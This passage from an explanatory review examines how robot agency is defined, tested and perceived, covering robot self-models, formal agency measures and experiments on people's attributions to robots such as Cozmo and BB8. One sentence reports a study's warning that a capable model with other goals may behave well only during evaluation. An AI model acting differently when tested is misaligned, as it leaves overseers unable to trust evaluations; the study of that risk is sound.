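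The robot then used the outlines it had recognised to build a model of the space its body occupies in different postures. With this self-model it touched a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts and reached through a hole in a board in 10 of 14. The self-model's overlap with the robot's true shape, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.90 when every outline was correct and 0.11 when the researchers deliberately mixed up half of them. Recognising its own body therefore affected what the robot could do, though a person chose where to put the lamp. A home robot would rarely have a camera watching it from outside, and a crowded room would contain more than two bodies to choose from.

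Prescott and colleagues note that recognising a body as one's own is also different from recognising oneself as the source of its movements. If a visitor lifted the humanoid's arm, the joint angles would still match the outline, and the network would still identify the robot correctly. But it couldn't detect that the visitor had caused the movement, because it didn't compare movements with the robot's own commands.

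### The "emergent self"

Chen and colleagues set out to give their robot a self-model. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, looked for something similar in robots that were not designed to have one. They reasoned that a robot's body stays the same as its tasks change, so the most stable part of its neural network should hold knowledge of the body. They call this part the "self" and in practice identify it as the largest group of neurons in each layer that tend to be active together. They don't claim that it is conscious or can reflect on itself.

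The researchers trained three simulated robots: one with four legs, one with six, and an arm that learned tasks such as hammering and closing a window. The four-legged robot learned to walk, then to turn on the spot, then to hop, and went through this cycle 50 times. It moved to the next behaviour when its score stopped improving, and kept the same network. For comparison, other four-legged robots learned a single behaviour for the same number of phases.

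At each change of behaviour, the researchers fed the old and new networks the same sensor readings, matched each neuron with its closest counterpart, and measured how much it had changed:

*gap = average change in the other neurons − average change in the "self" neurons*

Across 916 behaviour changes in ten runs, the gap averaged 16.9 percentage points. Robots that only walked showed almost no gap in the first layer and a modest one in the second. The six-legged robot and the arm also developed a stable group when their tasks changed. The researchers had picked out the "self" by its size, so its stability did not simply follow from the definition.

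A group of neurons could be stable and still do nothing useful, so the researchers ran two further tests. In the freezing test, they fixed the incoming connections of some neurons while a robot learned a new behaviour. If the "self" holds knowledge that every task needs, freezing it should do less harm than freezing the same number of other neurons. Robots with a frozen "self" did better by a median of 1.6% across 594 matched pairs of runs. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the pairs, the frozen "self" did better in 92.7% of the samples.

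In the lesion test, the researchers scrambled up to 40 neurons in each layer. They expected damage to the "self" to do more harm than damage elsewhere, and it did, by a median of 0.6% across 504 pairs. The effect went in the predicted direction in 91.3% of the samples, short of the 95% that researchers usually want, although support rose above 99% when they ranked the results within each type of change. The stable group probably helps robots learn new behaviours, but only a little.

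It is less clear that this group represents the body. The four-legged robot's body stayed the same, but so did the flat ground and gravity, and the rewards for turning and for hopping both penalised sideways drift and jerky movements. The stable neurons might reflect any of these. Giving the robot different legs while keeping its tasks would help to separate the possibilities. So would training a bodiless network on a series of changing tasks, since other researchers have found that networks which learn several tasks develop shared representations. Without that comparison, the study can't show that having a body produced the stable group.

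The study also gives little evidence of agency. Engineers set the goal of each behaviour by rewarding forward speed, rotation and upward speed. All the learning took place in simulation, and the physical four-legged robot only replayed recorded joint angles. A stable record of its own body could help a robot pursue goals, but a robot could also have such a record without pursuing any.

### What observers can see

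Someone who thinks that a body only makes agency visible can imagine copying the home robot's program into an exact simulation of the house, where it finds a simulated kitchen and steers around simulated chairs. The program pursues the same goals and adapts in the same way, so if the robot is an agent, its copy must be one too, even without a physical body.

This is a good argument against requiring a physical body, but the copy still has simulated wheels and a simulated camera, and without them it would have nothing to steer. The program also learned its habits by moving among real people, which the argument leaves out. Software could have the same agency as the robot, but the robot's body helped form that agency.

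A body makes some evidence easier to get, since anyone can put a chair in a robot's way and watch what it does. A body can also make a machine look more purposeful than it is. Kuniyoshi describes an insect-like robot with twelve legs, each driven by a formula that turned readings from that leg's own sensor into chaotic movement. The legs had few or no direct connections and affected one another mainly through the body they shared. Within a few seconds they settled into a regular walk. When the robot hit a wall, the pattern broke down, and after about 2.5 seconds a new one carried the robot in another direction.

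The robot did this without rewards, learning or any instructions about walls. Its body produced behaviour that engineers would otherwise have had to program. But the robot had no state that represented the wall and no goal of avoiding it, so it would not be an agent by the standard that Pettit applies to the sunflower, even though an onlooker might say that it had decided to turn away.

### Blocking a doorway

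A body changes what can go wrong, even if it adds nothing to agency. Küçükuncular (2026) points out in *Robots and AI are not one moral category* that a robot can collide with people, restrain them, touch them or block their way, however modest its intelligence. A chatbot that gives a frail woman bad advice about her pills can seriously harm her, but only if someone acts on the advice. A robot that stops in her doorway during a fire can trap her whatever she believes.

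Engineers therefore need different evidence that a robot is safe. Küçükuncular lists mechanical reliability, safe stopping and whether a person could override the robot in practice. For example, someone pinned against a wall by a robot can't use an emergency switch on its back. Robots also raise the same concerns as other AI systems, such as bias and loss of privacy, because many run the same kinds of software.

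These physical dangers don't depend on whether the robot is an agent, since a heavy automatic door can injure someone too. But learning can make a safety test outdated. The frozen robot keeps behaving as it did when engineers tested it, while the learning robot may start using a new route past the top of the stairs, so engineers would need to test it again.

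## How agency is tested, in robots and in their observers

It is hard to tell from a robot's movements whether it is an agent, because two robots can make the same movements for different reasons. Computer scientists have proposed formal tests, most of which check whether a goal explains what a system does, or what it would do if its circumstances changed. Psychologists have developed tests of whether people regard a robot as an agent.

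### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea of predictive success into a calculation. They describe the same system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". As an agent, it chooses whatever best achieves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. An observer works out how probable the system's behaviour would be under each description and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising odds in the light of evidence:

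*new odds = old odds × (probability of the behaviour if agent ÷ probability if device)*

Suppose someone blocks a home robot's usual route to its charging dock five times, in a different place each time. An observer estimates that the robot has a 0.8 chance of finding a new route each time if reaching the dock is its goal, and a 0.25 chance if it follows a fixed rule about turning at obstacles. The robot succeeds all five times. Each success multiplies the odds that the robot is an agent by 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 3.2, so five independent successes multiply them by about 336. If the observer began with odds of 1 to 100, they are now about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%.

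Orseau and colleagues start from even odds, which would give 336 to 1 here. The starting odds matter less as evidence accumulates. After three more successes, even someone who started at 1 to 10,000 would think the robot slightly more likely than not to be an agent.

The estimate of 0.25 is a more serious weakness. If the dock sends out an infrared signal, a robot with a fixed rule to turn towards it might also succeed 80% of the time. Success would then be equally likely under both explanations, so no number of successes would change the odds. An observer therefore has to compare the goal with the best available rule, which the observer may not have thought of.

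Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible rules could use only the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it, which still allowed about 280 trillion different rules. They compared several paths:

- When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, a rule predicted its path far better than any goal.
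- When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the goal description made the path about 940 times more probable than the device description did.
- When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away, it still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach at all.
- When it moved at random, neither description predicted its path well, and the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device.

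In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. This path looked more like the work of a device when the calculation assumed a single fixed goal, but strongly like the work of an agent when it allowed occasional changes of goal. Allowing for such changes would also matter when judging a home robot that sets off to greet a guest and turns back to charge.

A system can pass this test without continuing to learn. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go. Even when the network's weights are fixed and it doesn't search ahead, "it wants to win" describes its play much more briefly than a list of its weights. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

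*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test based on POMDPs, which are decision problems where some relevant facts are hidden, as when a robot cannot see who is in the next room. A system passes if someone can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about those facts, and its outputs as the best choices given those beliefs and a goal. This comes closer than comparing predictions to what defenders of the intentional view want, but few home robots would make the best choice every time.

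### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, or overall rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example to criticise methods that consider only what a system actually does. Someone who looked only at the result could conclude that the rock is there to stop the water.

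Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70*

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. Heading left now gives the 0.70 chance. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had time to learn about the ice, should start heading away from it. A mouse with a mere habit of turning right would keep turning right.

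The method can also distinguish a goal from a means to it. Suppose a home robot learns where its dock is whenever someone moves it. To test whether the robot's goal is to reach the dock or to get electricity, an experimenter could disconnect the dock from the mains, give the robot time to discover this, and then move the dock again. If the robot still learns the new position, docking is a goal in itself, but if it doesn't, the dock was only a means of getting power.

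Kenton and colleagues apply their definition strictly. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The training process in reinforcement learning also counts as an agent, but the policy it produces generally does not, because that policy stays frozen after training. A frozen network with a memory could still qualify. For example, Eko's underlying model never changed, but Eko revised its notes and then behaved differently.

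Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond in the best way to changes they know about. Real robots learn slowly and make mistakes, so an experimenter who stopped too soon could miss an agent. The procedure also fails when a person and a robot share a goal, because it treats all their decisions as those of one agent. This limitation matters for social robots because engineers may well design a home robot to share its family's goals.

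Others have adopted the definition or something close to it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its account of "functional agency" on it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* has a similar requirement, which comes from a division of systems into three classes. Class I systems only react, Class II systems have memory but transform their inputs by a fixed rule, and in Class III systems the rule itself changes with the system's own activity:

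*next rule = G(current rule, current output)*

The paper illustrates the classes with three simulated devices: a switch, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs, and a version of that component that also adjusts its own sensitivity. When the researchers fed in a wave of rising frequency, the ratio of output to input settled in the second device but kept shifting in the third. An observer could therefore detect that a device's rule was changing without seeing its design.

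But the function *G* stays the same, so someone could insist that the third device also follows a fixed rule, as an observer could say of the matchbox machine. Few people would call an electrical component an agent just because it adjusts its sensitivity. The paper acknowledges this and presents membership in the third class only as a necessary condition for agency.

*From Prediction to Self* (2026) uses a much weaker notion of agency, on which a system only has to influence what it observes through its own actions. Its test applies to small neural networks that predict their next observation. The researchers hide the system's latest action from the predictor while letting the action have its usual effect, and then calculate:

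*spike = prediction error with the action hidden ÷ normal prediction error*

If a robot normally predicts the direction of the table to within 2 degrees, and its error rises to 10 degrees when it has no record of its own turn, the spike is the ratio of the two errors, 5. A value well above 1 shows that the robot's movements affect what it sees and that its predictions take this into account. But a robot that wandered at random could get the same result without pursuing any goal.

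### A score for pursuing a goal

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that something is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly its behaviour points to a particular goal. They model what a system with that goal would do at every level of competence, from random to perfect, and choose the level that best predicts its actual behaviour. The score is the improvement over random guessing. For a choice between two options,

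*score = average log probability of the actual choices under the best model − log(1/2)*

A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, using natural logarithms. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always heads away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an optional minus sign to distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it.

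One test of the measure used a simulated grid where a program had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. The score fell towards zero as the program's moves became more random. It also fell as the target area grew, even though the program still behaved perfectly, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that the program is trying to succeed.

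Two of the limitations that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge are especially important for home robots. The score depends on which outcomes the researchers consider, so they could miss a goal they didn't think to measure. They also need to know what other policies would achieve in the same environment. A computer can run thousands of trials in a grid, but in a house the researchers would have to let the robot move at random, even near stairs, or rely on a simulation that might be inaccurate.

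Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, the cheese is replaced by a black hole that the mouse ends up in whichever way it moves, so nobody can tell whether the mouse wants to get there or is moving at random. This is not a serious problem for the measure, because a score of zero would mean only that the mouse's movements provide no evidence of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues say explicitly that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

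Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same movements in a simple maze. A home robot that comes to the kitchen at dinner may be seeking the people or the room. The family could find out which by eating in the garden, but finer distinctions would always remain to be tested. An observer can therefore rule out particular goals but can never settle on one complete description of what the robot wants. The same is true of people, and it is no reason to doubt that they have goals.

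Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the measure assumes one agent in surroundings that don't react to it. With two mice, the best move for each may depend on what the other does, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Social robots are in this position all the time, since a guest who sees a robot approaching may stop, step aside or come to meet it.

More recent tests have focused on language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates willingness from ability. A robot that fails to bring a cup from another room may be unable to open the door, or it may open doors when asked but not to get the cup. The paper counts only the second kind of failure as a lack of goal-directedness, and it reports that most of the models it tested were not fully goal-directed.

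*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes weaker evidence of systems' goals as they become more capable, because a model with other goals may behave well during evaluation. It therefore examines models' internal representations as well as their behaviour. The same precaution would be sensible for a home robot run by a language model, although a robot that only learns mealtimes is unlikely to detect that it is being tested.

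### Frames of reference

All these tests require an observer to make choices before measuring anything. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency itself is therefore relative to a frame of reference. They start from the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set out in 2009, but treat adaptation as a separate, fourth condition. A frame consists of one choice for each:

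- **Boundary:** what counts as part of the system. For a home robot, this might or might not include the distant computer that recognises faces.
- **Source of action:** which causes to include. The robot seems to start its own trip to the charger at midnight, unless the observer also includes the engineer who set the timer.
- **Goal:** what makes a goal meaningful. Someone could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C has the goal of setting the room to 20°C, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
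- **Adaptation:** which changes in behaviour count. A robot that turns left at a chair and right at a table is adapting if any change of output counts. If only a change of policy counts, it is following the same policy throughout.

Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues for the source of action, and Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables a researcher includes. In one of their examples, a learning program has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how good they are. A detailed model of this program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one.

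Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal proof for later. Their argument resembles Floridi and Sanders's point about levels of abstraction but covers more than adaptability. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* objects that the argument makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

This doesn't follow. A seated train passenger's speed also depends on the frame of reference, and may be 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track but zero relative to the carriage. Once someone has chosen the track as the frame, the passenger's opinion doesn't affect the speed. Similarly, an observer's choice to count only changes of policy as adaptation doesn't affect whether the frozen robot's policy will change.

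Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choices arbitrary, since they suggest that observers might select frames by how well the frames predict or explain what a system does. Both home robots adapt if any change of output counts, and neither does if the learning procedure is treated as part of a fixed rule, but only a frame based on changes of policy helps the family predict which robot will come at eight. It is also hard to find a sensible frame on which the frozen robot adapts but the learning robot does not.

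### Asking people about a robot

Tests of observers measure attributed agency, most simply with a questionnaire. Many of these questionnaires draw on a 2007 survey in which Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people judge minds along two dimensions, experience (which includes the capacity to feel pain or hunger) and agency (which includes self-control, memory and planning). A researcher can ask people to rate a robot on such capacities and calculate a score for each dimension.

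These ratings measure an overall impression of a mind, so they are a poor guide to weak functional agency. For example, a robot that shows emotions may get a higher agency score even if it is no better at pursuing goals. *EmoACT* (2025) found a small difference of this kind between two versions of one robot.

Perceived-agency scales, such as the one by Trafton and colleagues, include more direct questions about goals. But a guest who has watched a robot for ten minutes cannot know whether it can create a new goal, and will still give a rating.

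Serena Marchesi and colleagues introduced the InStance test in 2019 to measure whether people adopt the intentional stance towards a robot. It shows people pictures of a robot doing something, with two descriptions of the scene, one mechanical and one in terms of the robot's mind. They move a slider towards the description they find more plausible. For example, a robot reaching for a ball might be described as "tracking a round object" or "hoping to play".

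The researchers supply both descriptions, so the test measures a preference between them. Someone who thinks both are true has to leave the slider near the middle, as does someone who thinks neither is. A preference for the mental description might also mean only that it is a more natural way to talk.

Implicit measures avoid asking for an opinion. The best known is temporal binding, the apparent shortening of the time between an action and its effect that Roselli and colleagues used with iCub. In one version, a key press produces a tone after a short delay, and participants then hold down a key for as long as they think the delay lasted:

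*ratio = reproduced interval ÷ actual interval*

If someone reproduces a delay of 1,000 milliseconds as 850, the ratio is 0.85, and lower ratios mean stronger binding. People show binding for their own actions and often for actions they watch someone else perform. Psychologists usually take binding as a sign of a sense of agency, direct or vicarious, but some suggest it may reflect a more general tendency to link causes with effects.

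People can't easily fake binding, but it doesn't show what they think a robot can do. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) notes that researchers have also questioned whether implicit measures predict how well people do when they use a system. It measured people's sense of agency with six questions instead.

### Five minutes of keep-away

*Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors* (Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues, 2025) reported two binding experiments with Cozmo, the small wheeled toy that Pelikan and colleagues had lent to Swedish families. Earlier binding studies had mostly used humanoids such as iCub, whose human shape might itself encourage people to see them as agents.

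In the first experiment, 32 students reproduced the delay before a tone in four situations. They pressed a key themselves, watched the experimenter press it, watched Cozmo press it with its front arm, or heard a computer-generated tone in place of a key press. The actual delays ranged from 500 to 1,500 milliseconds. Binding was strongest for the students' own actions, followed by the experimenter's, Cozmo's and then the computer's tone.

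The students' responses to Cozmo fell into two clusters. Some students underestimated the delay about as much as they did for a human, while others judged it about as accurately as they did for the computer. Pascolini and colleagues suspected that the first cluster saw Cozmo as an agent and the second saw it as a machine.

They tested this by giving 112 new participants different introductions to the robot. Everyone first played a game of keep-away for about five minutes, sliding a cube towards Cozmo and pulling it back before the robot could tap it. One group could see the experimenter controlling Cozmo. For the other group, Cozmo appeared to act by itself and looked cheerful or disappointed after each turn. Everyone then did the binding tasks and answered questionnaires about the robot:

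| Measure | Saw the experimenter controlling Cozmo | Cozmo seemed to act by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mind attribution, from 1 to 9 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Adapted InStance test, from 0 to 100 (lower means a more mental description) | 75.9 | 47.2 |
| Share of Cozmo's parts given human labels, such as "face" | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Binding for Cozmo's key presses was stronger in the group that had seen the robot act by itself. In that group, it was weaker than for the experimenter's key presses but stronger than for the computer's tone. The group that had seen the experimenter control Cozmo showed no more binding for the robot than for the computer, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about 9 to 1.

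Pascolini and colleagues conclude that binding for a non-humanoid robot depends on first playing a social game with it. This is slightly misleading, because both groups played the same game, and some people in the first experiment had shown binding without playing at all. The groups differed in whether they saw the experimenter at the controls and whether Cozmo showed emotion. Either or both of these differences could explain the result.

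The results show that people's beliefs about a robot can affect binding when its capacities stay the same. The experimenter operated Cozmo during the binding task for both groups, in view of one group and from outside the room for the other. The people who showed vicarious agency for Cozmo were therefore responding to a robot that did not choose when to press the key. Cozmo was not an agent in this task by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it could not have changed its own policy if pressing the key had stopped producing the tone, although the experimenter could have made it do something else.

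People who watched the experimenter press the key showed strong binding, but those who watched him make Cozmo press it showed none, even though a person caused the tone both times. Binding may depend on seeing an agent make the movement, not just on knowing that an agent is responsible for it.

The InStance scores statistically accounted for the effect of the introduction on binding, which supports the idea that people's stance towards the robot matters. But participants completed that test last, so watching Cozmo press the key may have influenced their answers. The attributions were also modest. Even people who saw Cozmo act by itself gave it a mind-attribution score of 4.3, compared with 8.3 for the experimenter, and on average left the InStance slider close to the middle.

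### When the tests disagree

On the evening after the technician copies the habits, the learning robot and the frozen robot behave the same way, so Orseau and colleagues' calculation must give them the same odds of being agents. If someone keeps putting chairs in their way, both robots' odds will probably rise.

Kenton and colleagues' definition distinguishes the robots that same evening, because it depends on what they would do if circumstances changed. If dinner moved to eight, a robot that came at seven would no longer find company. Only the learning robot would change its policy in response, so only it is an agent by itself. Kenton and colleagues could still count the frozen robot as part of an agent if they included the months of learning that produced its habits, since it would have learned different habits with a different family.

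This verdict is strict, because the frozen robot can still find its way around a chair to the kitchen just by applying the policy it already has. Failing Kenton and colleagues' test is good evidence that the robot cannot revise its policy, but much weaker evidence that the policy serves no goal.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure can show which goal that might be. Suppose the family starts eating at seven on half of all evenings and at eight on the rest, and puts a candle on the table in the afternoon when dinner will be late. After some weeks, the learning robot has learned to use the candle and chooses the right time on 80% of both kinds of evening. The frozen robot comes at seven every evening. Their scores for two possible goals are:

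| Possible goal | Learning robot | Frozen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the kitchen when the family eats | 0.19 | 0 |
| Being in the kitchen at seven | 0 | 0.69 |

A researcher who tested only for the goal of joining the family would find no sign that the frozen robot was pursuing anything, but if they tested only for the goal of being in the kitchen at seven, they would think it much more goal-directed than the learning robot. If dinner were always at eight, the frozen robot would miss it every time, yet it would score 0.69 for joining the family because the measure doesn't distinguish reliable success from reliable failure. The minus sign that MacDermott and colleagues suggest would correct this.

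Guests who meet the robots on the first evening have no reason to rate one above the other. Suppose one group sees the technician beside the learning robot, holding what looks like a remote control but is switched off. Another group plays keep-away with the frozen robot, which cheers when it wins. If Pascolini and colleagues' results carry over to these robots, the guests would show more binding for the frozen robot and attribute more of a mind to it. Their answers might help the family guess which robot guests will greet, but the family would still have to move dinner to find out which robot can learn.

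## Design features that make people treat a robot as an agent

A guest who meets a family's robot at dinner can't change the family's mealtimes to test whether it learns, so the guest has to judge it by how it looks, moves, talks and reacts, and by what the family says about it. Researchers have varied each of these features to see how people's responses change, but few have directly measured how much agency people attribute to a robot. Most have asked whether the robot seems warm, alive, intelligent or socially present, and a feature can raise one of these ratings without changing another.

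### A ball that kept learning

Scheunemann and colleagues tested how a robot's learning affects observers, using a comparison much like the one between the learning robot and the frozen robot. They used BB8, a ball-shaped Star Wars toy whose head points in the direction of travel. In one condition, it kept updating its neural networks to increase predictive information, so that its sensor readings would be both varied and predictable. In the other, its networks had adapted before the experiment and no longer changed, so it still reacted to nudges, but always by the same rule.

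Twenty-four people, mostly university staff and students, spent about five minutes with each version. The robot rolled around a walled table 91 centimetres across, and participants could nudge or block it with a wand tipped with a table-tennis ball. Their only task was to find out whether the two versions differed. Scheunemann and colleagues avoided suggesting that the robot had a job, because people would then have judged it by how well it did it.

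Participants rated the learning version warmer by a median of 0.83 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.007). The effect size, *r*, was 0.56, where researchers usually call 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Participants also rated the learning version as more alive and more human-like (*r* = 0.64 for each), and more likeable (*r* = 0.42). Ratings of competence and intelligence hardly differed.

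The warmth score, however, does not measure agency. It comes from ratings on six words: happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate and emotional. These are closer to what psychologists call experience, the other main dimension on which people judge minds, and none concerns having goals or controlling one's own behaviour. Competence is arguably closer to agency, but learning had no effect on it.

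The two versions also differed in how they controlled their motors. The learning robot set the speed of each wheel directly, so it could reverse and wobble. The frozen robot used the toy's built-in balancing controller, which kept it mostly upright and moving forwards. Scheunemann and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why the learning robot seemed more alive. They also describe the two behaviours as hard to tell apart by eye, but most participants found them very different, according to the doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, *Autonomous and Intrinsically Motivated Robots for Sustained Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, 2020).

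### The "suicidal" robot and the one that faked it

In an earlier experiment, both versions had used the balancing controller. Sixteen people spent about ten minutes with each version, standing at the one open side of a table, where they had to stop the robot from rolling off (Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn, 2019, *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*). The researchers hoped people would think the robot was approaching them. But the robot couldn't sense the edge, and only one participant suggested that it might want attention. According to the later article, participants judged it "suicidal" instead.

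The frozen version mostly drove in circles and seldom came near the edge, which some participants took as a sign of alertness. Participants tended to rate it as more intelligent, although none of the differences in this small experiment was statistically significant. The learning version could get out of a pit in the table in less than 20 seconds, which excited the researchers more than it did the participants. Participants gave the robot little credit for its real ability to adapt because they judged it by whether it stayed on the table. Yet calling a robot suicidal attributes a goal to it, at least in jest, so a robot can seem less intelligent and more purposeful at the same time.

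Scheunemann's third experiment, with 36 people, used a better comparison. All the robots controlled their wheels directly, and the comparison robot's networks kept changing, but only by replaying changes recorded in an earlier session, so its behaviour shifted over time without adapting to the people or obstacles in front of it. Scheunemann calls this fake adaptation. One of the two learning versions had a sensor for how close the wand was, and so did the replaying robot.

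The replaying robot seemed about as alive as the learning ones, and the difference in warmth shrank:

| Experiment | People | Learning robot compared with | Same motor control? | Effect on warmth (*r*) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | Frozen robot | Yes | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Second | 24 | Frozen robot | No | 0.56 | 0.007 |
| Third, learning robot with wand sensor | 36 | Replaying robot | Yes | 0.33 | 0.049 |
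| Third, learning robot without wand sensor | 36 | Replaying robot | Yes | 0.14 | 0.39 |

Scheunemann concludes that intrinsic motivation makes a robot seem warmer, and reports in the thesis's abstract that the difference was significant in all three experiments. The first experiment's figures contradict this, and the others support a weaker conclusion. The effect was large only when the robots also moved differently. One of the three comparisons between pairs of robots gave a p-value of 0.049, which would not be significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. When Scheunemann asked people which robot they would like to meet again, 24 chose one of the two learning robots, seven chose the replaying robot and five had no preference, a split that could easily have arisen by chance. However, people tended to choose the robot they had rated warmest.

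People may need more than five minutes with a robot before its learning affects how they see it. In *Can a robot be perceived as a developing creature* (Lee, Park and Song, 2005), 40 people interacted with the robot dog AIBO for a month. For some of them AIBO developed over time, while for others it was fully mature from the start. People found the developing dog more lifelike, felt a stronger social presence (the sense of being with another social being) and responded to it more socially. The statistical analysis suggested that they responded more socially because they felt this presence.

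A month is a much more realistic test of a companion robot, but each of the four combinations of conditions had only about ten people. The experiment also doesn't show whether AIBO had to learn from its owner to produce the effect. A robot that unlocked new behaviours on a fixed schedule would also seem to develop, much as the replaying ball seemed to adapt.

### In the room or on a screen

People respond more strongly to a robot in the same room than to a robot or character on a screen, according to several studies that *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) reviews. They give it more personal space, are sometimes more willing to do what it asks, and show more sympathy when it appears to be in distress. In the most useful comparison, people reacted more emotionally to a robot in front of them than to a live video of one elsewhere. Both groups saw a real robot, so physical presence seems to matter.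 But a robot also looks smaller on a screen, which may explain some of the difference, since people respond differently to taller and shorter people too.

*Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, a review of 65 studies from 2003 to 2017, also cites earlier evidence that a physical body can make interactions more engaging and enjoyable. People can find a robot engaging or sympathize with it without thinking that it has goals. They can feel sorry for a robot in distress just as they do for a character in a film.

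A robot's physical presence does not always change how people see it. In *Gaze Cueing and the Role of Presence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people did not rate an iCub in the room as more alive, human-like or likeable than a virtual version. The researchers suggest that presence may matter more in complex interactions than in their simple task. This is plausible, since a robot that only turns its eyes does little that depends on being in the same room as someone.

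*Too good to be true* (2024), which compared humans and robots both in person and on a screen, suggests that people's expectations also matter. A picture of a human may disappoint people because it lacks the gaze and posture they look for in a human. They may expect fewer of these cues from a robot, and so miss them less in a picture of one.

### A vacuum cleaner beats a humanoid

A human-like body is an obvious way to make a robot seem like an agent, but it isn't necessary. Rozendaal and Levillain (2026), in *Delineating the Hybridity of Robotic Artifacts*, showed 103 people silent, black-and-white videos of six robots. People answered 27 questions about each, and a statistical analysis grouped the answers into seven dimensions. The agency dimension mainly reflected whether people thought that the robot would be in control of an interaction and that they would have to take account of its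 intentions and actions. The scores below are in standard deviations from the overall average:

| Robot | Agency | Sociability | Aliveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba vacuum cleaner | 0.43 | −0.53 | −0.62 |
| BigDog, a headless four-legged robot | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.88 |
| Nao, a small humanoid | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Blo-nut, a soft inflatable ring | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Industrial arm | 0.01 | −0.26 | −0.65 |
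| Desk lamp on wheels | −0.83 | 0.55 | −0.24 |

The Roomba ranked first for agency and last for sociability, while the lamp did the reverse. A robot can therefore seem to act by itself without seeming sociable or alive. Social robots need to be sociable, but adding a friendly face may not make them look more independent.

The videos differed in much more than the robots' shapes. The Roomba drove around an empty living room, filmed in close-ups that Rozendaal and Levillain think encouraged empathy, whereas Nao did yoga with children who held its hands and copied its movements. Different footage could easily change the ranking. A better test of form would show robots of different shapes behaving the same way.

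Human-like form can also count against a robot. Kahn (2007) notes that people may dislike a robot that looks human but can't behave like a human, and that an elderly person may not want a robot with a human-like face to help them to the bathroom. Animal-like form has limits too. The Psychologist describes research in which children met a live dog and AIBO, a robot dog that could chase a ball, offer its paw and show emotion with lights. The children saw the live dog as more real and more alive, and they prodded AIBO and picked it up as they would an object.

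### Gaze and good timing

People tend to look where others are looking. Psychologists measure this with gaze cueing, in which a face turns its eyes to one side and people respond faster if a target then appears there. People can also follow a robot's gaze. *Gaze Cueing and the Role of Presence in Human-Robot Interaction* found no significant difference in reaction times between an iCub robot in the room and a virtual iCub. However, arrows also direct attention, so following a robot's gaze is weak evidence that people regard it as an agent.

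A robot can also respond to what people have just done. In Jensen's *Effects of contingent robot response to the situatedness of human-robot interactions*, a small humanoid led people through physical exercises and showed in three different ways that it had registered the context. Each way affected people's impressions differently. Jensen also recorded how much water people drank and whether they drank when the robot prompted them. Such measures of behavior can pick up responses that a questionnaire would miss, but following a prompt does not by itself show that someone treats the robot as an agent, since people also follow prompts from parking machines.

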